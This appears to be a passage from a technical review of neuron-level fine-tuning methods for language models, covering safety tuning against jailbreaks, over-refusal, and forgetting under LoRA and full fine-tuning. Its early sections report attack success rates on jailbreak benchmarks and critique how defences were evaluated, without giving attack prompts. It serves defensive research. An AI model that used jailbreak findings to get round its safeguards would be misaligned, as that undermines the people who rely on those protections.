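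The two groups used different attacks and tested no models in common. The Llama-3.2 models come closest to an overlap, and SN-Tune did much better than average on them. On JailBreakV-28k, it reduced the attack success rate from 23.1% to 1.1% in the 1-billion-weight model and from 38.0% to 11.0% in the 3-billion one. Most of the bad results came from the Qwen3, Phi-4 and Gemma models. SN-Tune may work well on Llama models and less well on others.

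The choice of judge made an even bigger difference. After SN-Tune, Qwen2.5-7B had an attack success rate of 67.6% according to Qwen3Guard and 2.4% according to Llama Guard. If both judged the same answers, their verdicts differed on about 65% of them. The model had started at 69.4%, so SN-Tune achieved almost nothing by Qwen3Guard's measure but removed over nine-tenths of the successful attacks by Llama Guard's. Llama Guard labelled fewer answers unsafe, so it was the more lenient judge, although Behrouzi and colleagues call it the stricter one. Zhao and colleagues searched for keywords instead of using either judge. Having people read a sample of the disputed answers would help settle which judge was right.

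The training set-up may also have differed. Behrouzi and colleagues state that full fine-tuning, LoRA and NeST all used the same 20,000 examples, but they don't give the data, learning rate or number of passes for SN-Tune, which was very sensitive to these choices in the original experiments. The set of safety neurons was also unusually large in at least one case, since SN-Tune trained 599 million weights in Phi-4-mini, about 16% of the model.

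With its original training data, Circuit Breaker reduced the average attack success rate on WildJailbreak to 27.1%. After Behrouzi and colleagues added direct harmful requests to that data, the rate was 61.9%, well above that of the untouched models. They take this as evidence that Circuit Breaker generalises poorly, but since adding safety data made the models less safe, the method may simply have needed different settings.

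The low scores in the original SN-Tune experiments were measured on particular models and attacks with a keyword judge, and the high scores come from a re-implementation with unknown settings, so neither set is a sound basis for ranking SN-Tune against NeST. Running the original code on Llama-3-8B-Instruct against WildJailbreak, with both judges, would be the simplest way to find out how much of the reversal comes from the evaluation and how much from the re-implementation.

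NeST's own results should get the same scrutiny. They hold across ten models, two collections of jailbreaks and two judges, which is much better evidence than either group has for SN-Tune. But the team that designed NeST also ran all the tests, and the reversal in SN-Tune's results shows how far a method's results can fall when another team tests it.

### Does NeST refuse too much?

NeST's training includes harmless questions with helpful answers, which should discourage over-refusal. Behrouzi and colleagues tested this with 500 harmless questions, and the tuned models refused 0.9% of them on average.

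The questions came from Natural Reasoning, which also supplied the harmless examples for the probe and training. The result shows that the models still answer the kind of question they were trained to answer, but not how they treat harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as "How do I kill a frozen program?", or harmless requests to play a villain in a story. A model that refused all role-play would resist many jailbreaks and still pass this test.

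### General ability after NeST

Behrouzi and colleagues measured general ability with three tests. The figures are averages over their models.

| Test | Before NeST | After NeST |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 61.2% | 60.3% |
| ARC | 74.0% | 69.1% |
| MMLU | 60.9% | 57.2% |

The paper describes these changes as minor, which is fair for GSM8K. But on ARC and MMLU, the models lost on average about a tenth of their score above chance. Some models, including Qwen2.5-14B and Phi-4, kept their scores or improved slightly, so others must have lost more than the average. Smaller models such as gemma-2b-it were among the worst affected.

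I-CAN-Tune trains at least ten times as many weights as NeST with no loss on ARC and MMLU, so training few weights does not guarantee that a model keeps its abilities. The amount of training may matter more. NeST trains on about 19,000 examples five times, or about 95,000 in all, compared with at most 13,100 for I-CAN-Tune and 50 for SN-Tune.

The mathematics score held up best here, the reverse of what Joshi and colleagues found. One possible reason is that half of NeST's training examples are reasoning questions with written answers, which resemble GSM8K, while none has to be multiple choice. Some models may have lost little knowledge but become worse at answering with a single letter. Over-refusal is a less likely explanation because the biggest loss was on ARC, whose school science questions rarely sound dangerous.

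Behrouzi and colleagues report general ability scores only for NeST, not for full fine-tuning, LoRA or SN-Tune. Full fine-tuning used the same harmless examples and resisted jailbreaks slightly better, but it may have lost either more or less general ability than NeST. The experiment therefore supports NeST as a way to train very few weights, but it doesn't show whether training so few protects a model's other abilities.

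### Repairing models after later fine-tuning

RSN-Tune is meant to make refusals survive later training, while NeST can restore them afterwards. Behrouzi and colleagues tested ten models that other developers had fine-tuned from the ones in the main experiment, for purposes such as medicine, finance and Korean. Attacks on these models succeeded 53.8% of the time on average, compared with 44.5% for the models they came from. The biggest increase was in a version of Phi-4-mini trained for reasoning in Chinese, from 25.7% to 58.0%.

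They reused the list of neurons and clusters from each original model and trained new updates on safety examples. The average rate dropped to 0.8%, and no model stayed above 1.6%. A developer repairing a fine-tuned model could therefore skip the search but would still have to redo the training.

Behrouzi and colleagues did not measure how well these models perform the tasks they were made for. A medical model that resists jailbreaks could still give worse medical answers or refuse to discuss overdoses. NeST freezes most of what the developers trained, but the losses on ARC and MMLU show that freezing does not rule this out. Behrouzi and colleagues also did not repair the same models with LoRA, so we don't know whether the saved list of neurons is any better than a fresh adapter.

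### Neurons shared by safety and helpfulness

Neuron tuning works best when the selected neurons affect little besides the targeted behavior. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* that many neurons involved in safety also help make a model helpful. A later version appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 as *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*.

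The study compared each model before and after safety training. It measured how much each feed-forward neuron's activation differed between the two versions while a model was writing an answer, and called the 20,000 neurons with the largest differences safety neurons. These make up about 3% to 6% of the feed-forward neurons in the three models used, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B.

To check that these 20,000 neurons affect behaviour, they continually replaced the neurons' activations in the less safe version with those of the safer version while the less safe version wrote an answer. This recovered over 90% of the improvement from safety training. Doing the same with 20,000 random neurons, spread over the layers in the same way, had no such effect.

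Chen and colleagues then trained another copy of each model to be more helpful and found the neurons that changed most in the same way as before. About 15,000 neurons were on both lists. When they copied the activations of these shared neurons from the helpful model into the safe one, it became more helpful and less safe. Copying in the other direction made the helpful model safer and less helpful. This happened in all three models, which suggests that the same neurons affect both safety and helpfulness, but that each requires different activations.

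This problem affects any method that relies on a mask. A mask can keep training away from neurons that matter only for other abilities, but it can't separate two uses of the same neuron. Choosing neurons more carefully would help only if enough of the behaviour depended on neurons outside the overlap, and RSN-Tune's partial success suggests that it may not.

The experiment probably overstates the conflict, though. Chen and colleagues measured helpfulness on prompts from a safety benchmark, many of which are harmful. A more helpful answer to a harmful request is often less safe, whichever neurons produce it. Scoring helpfulness on ordinary requests would show whether users with harmless questions get less helpful answers. The two training sets also came from the same collection of conversations, which could make the lists of neurons more alike. The training method could only rescale feed-forward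 activations, so the results may not carry over to models whose developers trained all the weights.

Pan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *NeuronTune*, report a much smaller overlap, but one that is similar relative to chance. They selected up to 2,000 feed-forward neurons that contribute to safe answers under attack and up to 2,000 that contribute to useful answers, and found 64 to 104 on both lists. Two random lists of 2,000 neurons from Llama-3.1-8B would share only about nine, and two random lists of 20,000 from Llama-2-7B would share about 1,100. The overlap is therefore up to about 12 times what chance would produce in *NeuronTune* and 13 times in the Llama-2-7B experiment.

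NeuronTune leaves the weights frozen and learns a factor that multiplies each selected neuron's activation. Safety examples and ordinary questions both influence these factors. If they push a shared neuron's factor in opposite directions, it tends to stay near 1, which leaves the neuron almost unchanged. With NeuronTune, Llama-3.1-8B refused 49.7% of jailbreaks, up from 10.8%, and only 3% of harmless requests, up from 2%. Its MMLU accuracy still fell from 64.4% to 60.9%, about the same loss as with NeST.

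Adjusting more safety neurons made the model refuse more jailbreaks, but also more harmless requests. With the number of usefulness neurons held at 500, going from 500 to 2,000 safety neurons raised the refusal rate for jailbreaks from 41% to 84%. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 7%, and the model's answers to those requests became noticeably less varied.

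## Keystone neurons and random masks: does it matter which neurons are tuned?

Most neuron-tuning methods try to avoid neurons that every task uses. RSN-Tune, for example, leaves out foundation neurons, and Yu and Ananiadou showed the risk of changing general neurons when they ruined a model's arithmetic by zeroing just two. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026), Ji, Chen and colleagues instead trained only the neurons that are highly active on every kind of task, which they call keystone neurons. They report that the model improved at mathematics and kept most of its other abilities.

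If opposite ways of choosing neurons both work, the choice may matter less than it seems. Experiments that train randomly chosen parts of a model also suggest this.

### Finding keystone neurons with four prompts

Ji and colleagues need only four prompts to search both the attention and the feed-forward matrices. One set consists of a multiple-choice question about file systems, a geometry problem, a request for a short Python function and a word problem in Chinese about chocolates.

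The model answers each prompt p, and they record the output a of every neuron at each of the T tokens it writes. A neuron's score on that prompt is its average size:

score on p = (1/T) × Σ |a at token t|

Within each weight matrix, they keep only the neurons that score among the highest on all four prompts. They then rank these neurons and switch off a growing share, starting with the highest-ranked, until the model stops working.

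In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, switching off 90 selected neurons out of about 1.2 million was enough to reduce accuracy to zero on MMLU, MATH500 (500 competition problems), a programming test and a test of mathematics in several languages. Switching off 90 random neurons lowered MMLU only from 71.3% to 70.6%, and it took about 144,000 random neurons to bring all four scores to zero. The selection depended little on the prompts used, since five sets with no questions in common gave neurons that overlapped by 97% on average.

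The collapse is partly built into the method, since Ji and colleagues kept going until they found a set of neurons that caused one, but it took surprisingly few neurons. Lost knowledge alone can't explain a score of zero on MMLU, because guessing would get 25%. The models must have stopped giving answers that the scorer could read. Qwen3-8B also scored zero on all four tests, but its perplexity on web text rose only from 15.7 to 19.5, so it could still predict ordinary text fairly well.

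### Training only the keystone neurons

Ji and colleagues then trained two Llama models on 10,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions, going through the set twice. They fully fine-tuned one copy of each model and trained only the keystone neurons in another. They kept the order of the problems and the learning rate the same for both copies.

| Model | Training | MATH500 | GSM8K | MMLU | Programming |
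|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | 49.6 | 83.4 | 70.9 | 53.2 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 31.4 | 70.1 | 62.5 | 32.2 |
| | Keystone neurons only | 51.2 | 84.3 | 69.8 | 55.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | None | 23.6 | 29.3 | 41.1 | 24.6 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 25.0 | 45.0 | 41.4 | 33.1 |
| | Keystone neurons only | 29.8 | 50.3 | 44.8 | 33.9 |

Full fine-tuning on mathematics made the larger model much worse at mathematics, so this run is a poor baseline. The same model without fine-tuning would have scored higher on every test in the table. Either the settings were unsuitable or the worked solutions were worse than what the model could already produce. Ji and colleagues tried only one learning rate.

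Keystone tuning barely changed the larger model. It solved eight more of the 500 problems in MATH500, a gain of 1.6 points, but a score near 50% on a test of that size has a margin of error of about four points either way. Tuning that teaches a model very little will also cause little forgetting, so the stable MMLU score doesn't show that keystone neurons are a good place to store new skills.

The smaller model gives better evidence. Training only 42 keystone neurons raised its GSM8K score by 21 points. Some of that gain may come from formatting, because the scorer accepts a final answer only inside a particular marker and every training solution ends with one. MMLU and programming scores also improved, which is easier to explain by better-formatted answers than by new knowledge of law or history.

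Ji and colleagues also trained both models to label users' messages as safe or unsafe. The larger model's accuracy rose from 71.5% to 82.8% with keystone tuning and to 75.7% with full fine-tuning. They report no tests of general ability after this training.

### How far did the weights move?

According to Ji and colleagues, keystone tuning changed the keystone weights of the larger model by an average of 0.00000005. Full fine-tuning changed the same weights by 0.00027, about 5,400 times as much. They conclude that keystone tuning makes very small adjustments to channels that carry a lot of information.

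Whether such a small change has any effect depends on the numerical precision of the weights, which the paper doesn't report. Meta distributes Llama models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near a weight of 0.01, the values that bfloat16 can represent are about 0.00006 apart, so a change of 0.00000005 is less than a thousandth of the gap and is lost to rounding. If the final weights were in this format, an average change that small would mean that about one weight in 1,200 had moved to the next value and the rest had not changed.

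A 32-bit format can store the change, because its values near 0.01 are only about 0.000000001 apart, but the change would be just 0.0005% of the weight. Ji and colleagues multiplied the outputs of all the keystone neurons by various factors and found that performance hardly changed when the factor was close to 1. It would be strange if a far smaller change raised a model's GSM8K score by 21 points.

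The figure is also hard to reconcile with the training procedure. On the first batch of problems, the keystone weights have the same gradients in both runs, because the models are still identical. Training used AdamW, a common version of gradient descent that rescales each gradient, so a typical step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate. The learning rate peaked at 0.00002, which is 400 times the reported total movement, and training took about 625 steps. Steps in opposite directions would have to cancel almost perfectly to leave a total that small.

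A likelier explanation is that the average includes weights that were frozen. The keystone neurons are 0.0072% of the model's neurons. If Ji and colleagues divided the total movement by the number of weights in the whole model, the trained weights would have moved by about:

0.00000005 / 0.000072 ≈ 0.0007

That is two or three times as far as they moved in full fine-tuning, and it is plausible for 625 steps at this learning rate. If this guess is right, it would reverse the interpretation, because keystone tuning would work by moving a few weights a long way. Counting the weights that differ after training and measuring how far each moved would settle the question.

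Ji and colleagues did not train a random or high-norm set of 90 neurons either, although they used both kinds as controls when they switched neurons off.

### Training weights chosen at random

Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, picked individual weights at random from W_Q and W_V in OPT, an older family of language models. They trained these weights on 1,000 examples of each of 11 language tasks, one task at a time, and froze everything else. The figures are average scores over the 11 tasks, with the best learning rate for each method.

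| Method | Share of weights trained | OPT, 125 million weights | OPT, 1.3 billion | OPT, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 62.4 | 70.2 | 75.8 |
| LoRA | 0.05% to 0.24% | 62.0 | 70.8 | 75.9 |
| Random weights | 0.1% | 62.1 | 70.9 | 75.8 |
| Random weights | 0.01% | 60.6 | 70.3 | 76.1 |
| Random weights | 0.001% | 57.0 | 66.7 | 75.2 |

Training a random 0.1% of the weights worked as well as LoRA or full fine-tuning in all three models. In the largest model, training a random 0.001% (roughly 130,000 weights) came within a point of both methods. That is fewer weights than I-CAN-Tune trained in 40 columns.

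Earlier researchers had used random masks as a weak baseline. Xu and Zhang argue that the masks did badly because the learning rates were too low. The sparsest masks needed rates of up to 0.1, at which the other methods diverged. The trained weights also ended up further from where they started.

A simple example shows why. Suppose a model's output is the sum of 10,000 weights and is too low by 1. If all the weights can change, each has to rise by only 0.0001. If only 100 can change, each has to rise by 0.01. With a loss of half the squared error, the gradient for every weight has the same size as the error, so the learning rate that corrects the error in one step is 1 divided by the number of trained weights:

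| Weights trained | Change in each | Straight-line distance from the start | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Using the higher rate on all 10,000 weights would raise the output by 100 instead of 1, and the next step would overshoot even further in the opposite direction. With only 100 trainable weights, the same rate raises the output by the intended 1. Xu and Zhang found the corresponding pattern in real models. Masking reduces the curvature of the loss, which allows larger steps, and it leaves the solution further from the starting weights, so larger steps are also needed.

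So comparing neuron sets of different sizes at a single learning rate can put the smaller ones at a disadvantage. In I-CAN-Debias, Zhang and colleagues report one rate, 0.0001, for all neuron tuning, though their sets ranged from 2.8 to 15.3 million weights. In all three models, the smallest set contained the neurons with the largest responses, and tuning it gave the worst score on jailbroken BBQ. Those may have been the wrong neurons to tune, or they may have needed a higher rate.

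Random masks work less well when they select too few weights. When Xu and Zhang trained the 1.3-billion-weight model on all the available examples of a reading-comprehension task, it scored 81.2% with full fine-tuning, 80.1% when they trained a random 0.1% of the weights, and only 72.2% with a random 0.001%. More importantly for fairness training, they tested each model on the task it had just learned, so their main results show that training random weights can teach a model a task, but not that it leaves other abilities unharmed.

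### More recent tests of random and chosen weights

*The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) tests the same idea with newer models and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and a program checks its answers. The experiment used 20 random masks, each covering 1% of the weights, to train two small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics and sorting words alphabetically. Nearly all the masks did as well as full training or better.

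Any two masks shared about 0.5% of their combined weights, as expected by chance. The good results therefore can't depend on a core of essential weights that every mask happened to include, so no single set of weights has to be trained for these tasks. Some sets could still be better than others on harder tasks or when training a smaller share of the weights.

An earlier experiment seems to suggest the opposite. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning leaves over 70% of a model's weights unchanged. Repeating the training with those weights frozen from the start produced a model with over 99.9% of its weights identical to the first model's.

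But that mask comes from a completed training run. Freezing weights that would not have changed anyway should make little difference, so the second run should follow the first. The result shows that this set is sufficient, and the random masks show that many others are too.

There is also some evidence that choosing which neurons to tune helps. In *Let’s Focus on Neuron*, Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2025) first fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on translation and noted which neurons changed direction most. They then trained only those neurons in the original model. To test the choice, they started with the 3% of neurons that had changed most and added either the next most changed or the least changed. The scores are for English-to-Chinese translation, and higher is better.

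| Neurons trained | Score |
|---|---|
| Top 3%, plus the next 3% | 81.9 |
| Top 3%, plus the next 9% | 82.1 |
| Top 3%, plus the least changed 3% | 81.5 |
| Top 3%, plus the least changed 9% | 80.8 |
| LoRA, similar number of weights to 9% of neurons | 81.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 74.5 |

Adding the least changed neurons lowered the score by 0.5 to 1.3 points. Even the worst of these sets nearly matched LoRA and beat full fine-tuning by six points, so freezing most of the model mattered much more here than the exact choice of neurons. The authors conclude that an approximate selection is good enough. However, every set included the best 3% of neurons, and the authors did not train a purely random set.

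### Finding a fact and editing it

The case for choosing neurons carefully rests on the intuition that it is best to change a behaviour where the model produces it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this for facts such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. They used GPT-J, a 6-billion-weight model, and 652 facts it had answered correctly.

To find where the model held a fact, they used a method called causal tracing:

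1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in the city of" and store its internal vectors.
2. Add random noise to the words "Space Needle" and run it again. In this example, the probability of "Seattle" falls from 92% to 0.1%.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back the stored vectors at a few neighbouring layers. The more the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the more information about the fact those layers carry.

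Next, they used ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by changing one feed-forward matrix, to make the model give a false answer. They did this at nine layers and compared each edit's success with the tracing result for the same fact and layer.

The tracing results were almost unrelated to how well edits worked. At layer 6, where researchers normally apply ROME to this model, the correlation was −0.13, so edits worked slightly less well where tracing had found more of the fact. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

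ROME's average scores were above 96% at every layer but the last, which may have left little variation to predict. Hase and colleagues therefore tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these tests, the layer explained much less of the variation, 58.5% on average, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. The researchers got similar results when they located facts by setting internal vectors to zero, which is closer to how Zhang and colleagues find neurons.

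One suggested explanation is that an edit at one layer can override what other layers add, because information builds up from layer to layer. If so, causal tracing can correctly identify where the model carries a fact without showing where to edit it. The experiments used whole layers and short factual sentences, so they don't show that the same is true of single neurons or fairness.

### The best possible edit at random places

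Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, came closer to neuron tuning by training an edit at each location they tested. They tried to make Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, answer TruthfulQA questions truthfully.

Wang and Veitch began with an existing method, inference-time intervention. It trains a simple classifier on each attention head's output to tell true answers from false ones, and selects the 16 heads whose classifiers are most accurate. For each selected head, it subtracts the average output on false answers from the average on true ones, and adds a multiple of this difference to the head's output whenever the model runs. They compared these 16 heads with 16 random sets of 16 heads. The selected heads did far better, and many of the random sets had no noticeable effect.

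That result is weaker evidence that truthfulness depends on the selected heads than it seems, because the method uses the same internal vectors to choose the heads and to calculate the edit. A head with a poor classifier also gets a poor edit, even if a better edit at that head would work.

They therefore used training to find the best edit for any given set of heads. The training examples were pairs of true and false answers, and the objective was to make the true answer more likely relative to the false one. The edit adds this to a layer's output:

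(a · o) × Σ W_h b_h

Here o holds the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, and W_h is the part of the output matrix that belongs to head h. The trained parameters are a, which determines the edit's strength for a given text, and a vector b_h for each chosen head, which determines what the edit adds. b_h stays at zero for all other heads.

With trained edits, the difference disappeared. Training an edit on the 16 selected heads worked about as well as training one across all the heads, but in many cases 16 random heads also worked about as well. Wang and Veitch scored each model's written answers for both truthfulness and informativeness, so a model could not score well by declining to answer.

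They then tried editing single heads, choosing 24 at random. For five of these heads, the edit worked as well as editing all the heads, and none of the five had an accurate classifier. If five separate heads can each control truthfulness, successfully editing one of them doesn't show that truthfulness is located there. The learning rate rose from 0.0001 for all heads to 0.0005 for 16 and 0.002 for one, which fits the pattern Xu and Zhang found.

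An edit to a "single head" is less local than it sounds. It adds its correction through one head, but its strength, a · o, can depend on all 32 heads in the layer. The experiment covers one behaviour in one older model and did not test unrelated abilities such as mathematics. What Wang and Veitch call aligning the full model was a rank-1 LoRA on the attention output matrices, not full fine-tuning.

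The selected heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice scores, which measure the probability the model assigns to a given answer, but this advantage did not appear in the answers the model generated.

The difference between fixed and trained edits helps explain results from the fairness experiments. KnowBias and deactivation both make fixed edits, and in KnowBias random neurons worked much less well than selected ones. Training can adapt to whichever neurons are tuned, so selected and random neurons may give similar results after training even if deactivating them has very different effects.

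### Neurons chosen by norm as a rival to I-CAN-Tune

I-CAN-Debias contains one comparison of this kind, between neurons with a good CAN-Score and neurons with the largest norm. These are averages over the three models:

| Test | Original model | Largest norm, tuned | I-CAN-Tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 71.3 | 97.6 | 97.6 |
| Jailbroken BBQ | 43.5 | 86.6 | 91.5 |
| ImBias | 83.8 | 87.6 | 89.4 |
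| SALAD | 94.3 | 94.9 | 94.8 |
| General ability | 72.3 | 72.9 | 72.9 |

Tuning the largest-norm neurons gave the whole gain on plain BBQ, about 90% of the gain on jailbroken BBQ and about two-thirds of the gain on ImBias. Most of the benefit therefore came from the training questions, and this much simpler way of choosing neurons was enough to get it.

There are good arguments for the CAN-Score. Both methods used the same training data, and the CAN-Score's lead under jailbreaks was largest in Mistral-7B, where the two sets were about the same size, though it shrank to 0.7 points in Llama-3.1-8B. In the Llama models, I-CAN-Tune trained just over half as many weights as the other method and still scored at least as well on jailbroken BBQ and ImBias. If smaller sets need higher learning rates, using one rate for both methods put I-CAN-Tune at a disadvantage in those models.

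But the advantage may be limited to certain kinds of test. It appears on jailbroken BBQ and ImBias but not on SALAD, the only one of the three where the model writes its own answer. This resembles what Wang and Veitch found, although SALAD left so little room for improvement that a real advantage could easily have gone unnoticed.

High-norm neurons also differ from random ones because a column with large weights tends to have a large effect on the model. When Ji and colleagues switched off 90 high-norm neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the MATH500 score fell from 49.6% to 29.5%, while switching off 90 random neurons lowered it only to 48.6%. Norm may be a quick way to find neurons that are easy to train effectively, so we can't infer from the good results for high-norm neurons how well random neurons would do.

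### The missing control

Zhang and colleagues do not report training random neurons, although the random sets from their deactivation experiment would have been suitable. Those sets had the same distribution over layers and matrices as the CAN selection. This matters because the selected neurons cluster in later layers, and about 30% of them are in the value matrices. If value neurons in later layers are simply better to train, random neurons from the same places would work just as well.

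A useful version of the control would train 19 random sets of neurons for each model. Each random set would exclude the CAN neurons but have the same number of columns from each matrix in each layer as the CAN set. If the CAN set were no better than the random sets, it would have only a 1 in 20 chance of coming first. All 20 sets should have the same training questions and the same choice of learning rates, perhaps three, with the best rate for each set picked on development questions, not test questions.

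The random sets would take 57 training runs per model, which is feasible because each run needs at most about 410 updates. The tests should include disambiguated BBQ questions and GSM8K. General ability matters as much as fairness, because the experiments with random weights and random heads provide little evidence about forgetting. Tuning random neurons might improve BBQ answers as much as tuning selected ones but do more damage to other abilities, which would be a good reason to select neurons carefully.

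If the CAN set beat all the random sets on jailbroken BBQ or kept more general ability than they did, that would be the first direct evidence that the score identifies better neurons to train. If it ranked in the middle, the deactivation results would still show that the selected neurons matter for answering "can't tell", but developers could skip the search. Testing another 19 random sets, drawn from all layers without matching, would show whether they could also skip choosing the layers.

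The search is the most compute-intensive part of the method. For Llama-3-8B, testing 197,000 neurons on 20 questions in each of six categories takes nearly 24 million measurements before training begins.

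## LoRA, learning rates and CANS: what causes forgetting and what limits it

The case for neuron tuning is based on the assumption that a model forgets less if fewer of its weights change. How far those weights move, and how much the model's old abilities depend on them, could matter more. A short calculation shows how these three factors are related.

### Distance and curvature

Suppose L measures a model's errors on its old abilities, and further training moves each weight by a small amount δ. Then, approximately:

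L after ≈ L before + Σ (slope × δ) + ½ Σ (curvature × δ²)

Each sum runs over all the weights. The slope is how steeply L rises as a weight increases, and the curvature is how quickly that slope changes. The original training has already brought L close to a low point, where the slopes are near zero, so the middle term almost disappears:

damage ≈ ½ Σ (curvature × δ²)

Moving a weight of curvature 100 by 0.1 raises the loss by ½ × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5. The same change to a weight of curvature 1 raises it by only 0.005, and that weight would have to move by 1 to raise the loss by 0.5. The formula ignores interactions between weights and holds only for small changes.

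Freezing weights limits where the change happens but not how large it is, and it can make forgetting worse. In the earlier toy example with 10,000 weights, training all of them moves each by 0.0001, while training only 100 moves each by 0.01. If every weight has a curvature of 1, the damage is 0.00005 in the first case and 0.005 in the second, so freezing 99% of the weights makes the damage a hundred times larger for the same gain. Freezing would reduce the damage only if the 100 trained weights had less than a hundredth of the average curvature.

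In practice, full fine-tuning also moves weights that do little for the new task, because AdamW rescales the gradients and can give a weight with a tiny gradient a sizeable step. Freezing those weights prevents this. Whether neuron tuning reduces forgetting therefore depends on which effect is larger, which has to be tested by experiment.

### LoRA against full fine-tuning

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on programming and on mathematics, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning and trying a range of learning rates for each. They measured forgetting by the average score on three multiple-choice tests: the harder ARC set, HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation of an event) and WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to).

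After training on programming questions, the average was 50.9% with LoRA at rank 64 and 41.4% with full fine-tuning. LoRA had almost no advantage after training on mathematics questions, where the average was 56.7% with LoRA at rank 256 and 55.9% with full fine-tuning.

LoRA probably forgot less than full fine-tuning in programming partly because it had learned less. At rank 64, it solved about 42% of the problems on a programming test, compared with about 50% for full fine-tuning. But at rank 256, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on that test and still forgot less. In mathematics, full fine-tuning offered a slightly better balance of learning and forgetting.

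In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) trained RoBERTa on six text-classification tasks with each method. Both methods reached the same accuracy, but full fine-tuning caused more forgetting. At high learning rates, however, LoRA caused more forgetting than full fine-tuning. An unsuitable value of alpha, a constant that scales the product BA, also increased forgetting under LoRA without changing accuracy on the new task. When the researchers trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, it forgot more of the earlier tasks with LoRA than with full fine-tuning.

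They traced much of LoRA's forgetting to what they call intruder dimensions. Any weight matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each with its own strength. After full fine-tuning, the strongest patterns closely resemble those in the original matrix. After LoRA, some of the strongest patterns resemble none of the original ones, and these are the intruder dimensions.

To test whether these patterns cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened them after training. In a Llama-2-7B model trained on mathematics, reducing the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its size removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the new task by only 0.1%. Weakening original patterns of similar strength made forgetting worse. Some of LoRA's changes were therefore unnecessary for the new task and harmful to old abilities, even though LoRA trains few parameters.

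### How learning rates change the comparison

Full fine-tuning has a reputation for causing forgetting partly because it is often run with poor settings. Joshi and colleagues trained every weight of Qwen2.5-7B on three tasks: chemistry questions, choosing software tools and their inputs, and questions from the US bar exam. They tried seven learning rates, from 0.000005 to 0.0001, with three batch sizes (the number of examples per update), making two passes through the data each time. They measured nine abilities the model already had, and called an average loss of more than 2 points mild forgetting and more than 12 points catastrophic.

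Higher learning rates improved the new skill up to a point but also increased forgetting. The table compares two ways of choosing among the 21 settings, one based on the best sum of new gain and old ability and the other based only on the new task. All figures are in percentage points.

| New task | Gain, best balance | Old ability lost | Gain, new task only | Old ability lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
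| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 36.8 | 8.5 |
| Software tools | 28.5 | 2.8 | 28.5 | 2.8 |
| Law | 23.3 | 9.9 | 23.3 | 9.9 |

In chemistry, the last 2 points of gain came with a 7-point loss of old ability. No setting taught law well without substantial forgetting. When Joshi and colleagues allowed a loss of at most 2 points, the best gain was only 7.3. Good settings can therefore remove most of the forgetting for some tasks but not for all.

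The most extreme contrast comes from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the models in I-CAN-Debias. Joshi and colleagues trained it on MMLU questions and measured five other abilities, all of which require written answers. With a learning rate of 0.00005 and batches of 128, its MMLU score rose by 9.3 points and its scores on the other abilities fell by 33.0. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and batches of 16, its MMLU score rose by 12.1 points and the other scores rose by 0.6. Every weight was trainable in both runs, so the number of trainable weights can't explain the difference.

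The distance the weights moved doesn't easily explain the difference in forgetting either. The gentler run made eight times as many updates at a fifth of the learning rate. Its weights could have moved 1.6 times as far as the harsher run's if every step had pointed the same way, or a little over half as far if the steps had pointed in random directions. Neither difference seems large enough to account for the gap between no forgetting and a loss of 33 points. Joshi and colleagues also tracked how far the weights moved during training and found no noticeable difference between runs with catastrophic forgetting and runs without it.

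This result is evidence against using plain distance to predict forgetting, but not against the curvature formula, because plain distance treats sensitive and insensitive weights alike. A better test would multiply each weight's squared movement by its curvature, add up the results, and check whether the total predicts forgetting.

Large steps might also take the model outside the region where the formula holds. On a simple loss of ½ × curvature × w², one step of ordinary gradient descent gives:

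new w = (1 − learning rate × curvature) × w

If the learning rate times the curvature is below 2, w shrinks towards zero, but above 2, each step overshoots zero by more than the last. A modest increase in the learning rate can therefore make training unstable in the most sharply curved directions, which could produce a sudden collapse. This is only a possible explanation, because AdamW follows a more complicated rule and Joshi and colleagues leave the cause open.

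This sensitivity to settings is another reason to distrust the full fine-tuning baselines in I-CAN-Debias and the keystone-neuron experiments. Joshi and colleagues suggest a search that takes four runs instead of 21. It starts with small batches and a middling learning rate, then lowers the rate if old abilities fall by more than 2 points and raises it if they don't. This search found the best setting for two of their tasks and one within 2.7 points of the best for the third. The runs in I-CAN-Debias were short, so four more to get a fairer baseline would have been practical.

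Joshi and colleagues didn't test LoRA, so their results don't show whether it would do better than full fine-tuning if both had good settings. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* did vary the learning rate for both, and full fine-tuning did better in its experiments.

### Why multiple-choice tests can miss forgetting

Even the best-balanced run on law shows how much a multiple-choice exam can miss. These are Qwen2.5-7B's scores before and after that run:

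| Test | Form of the answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Fixed options | 71.8 | 71.6 |
| HellaSwag | Fixed options | 62.0 | 60.9 |
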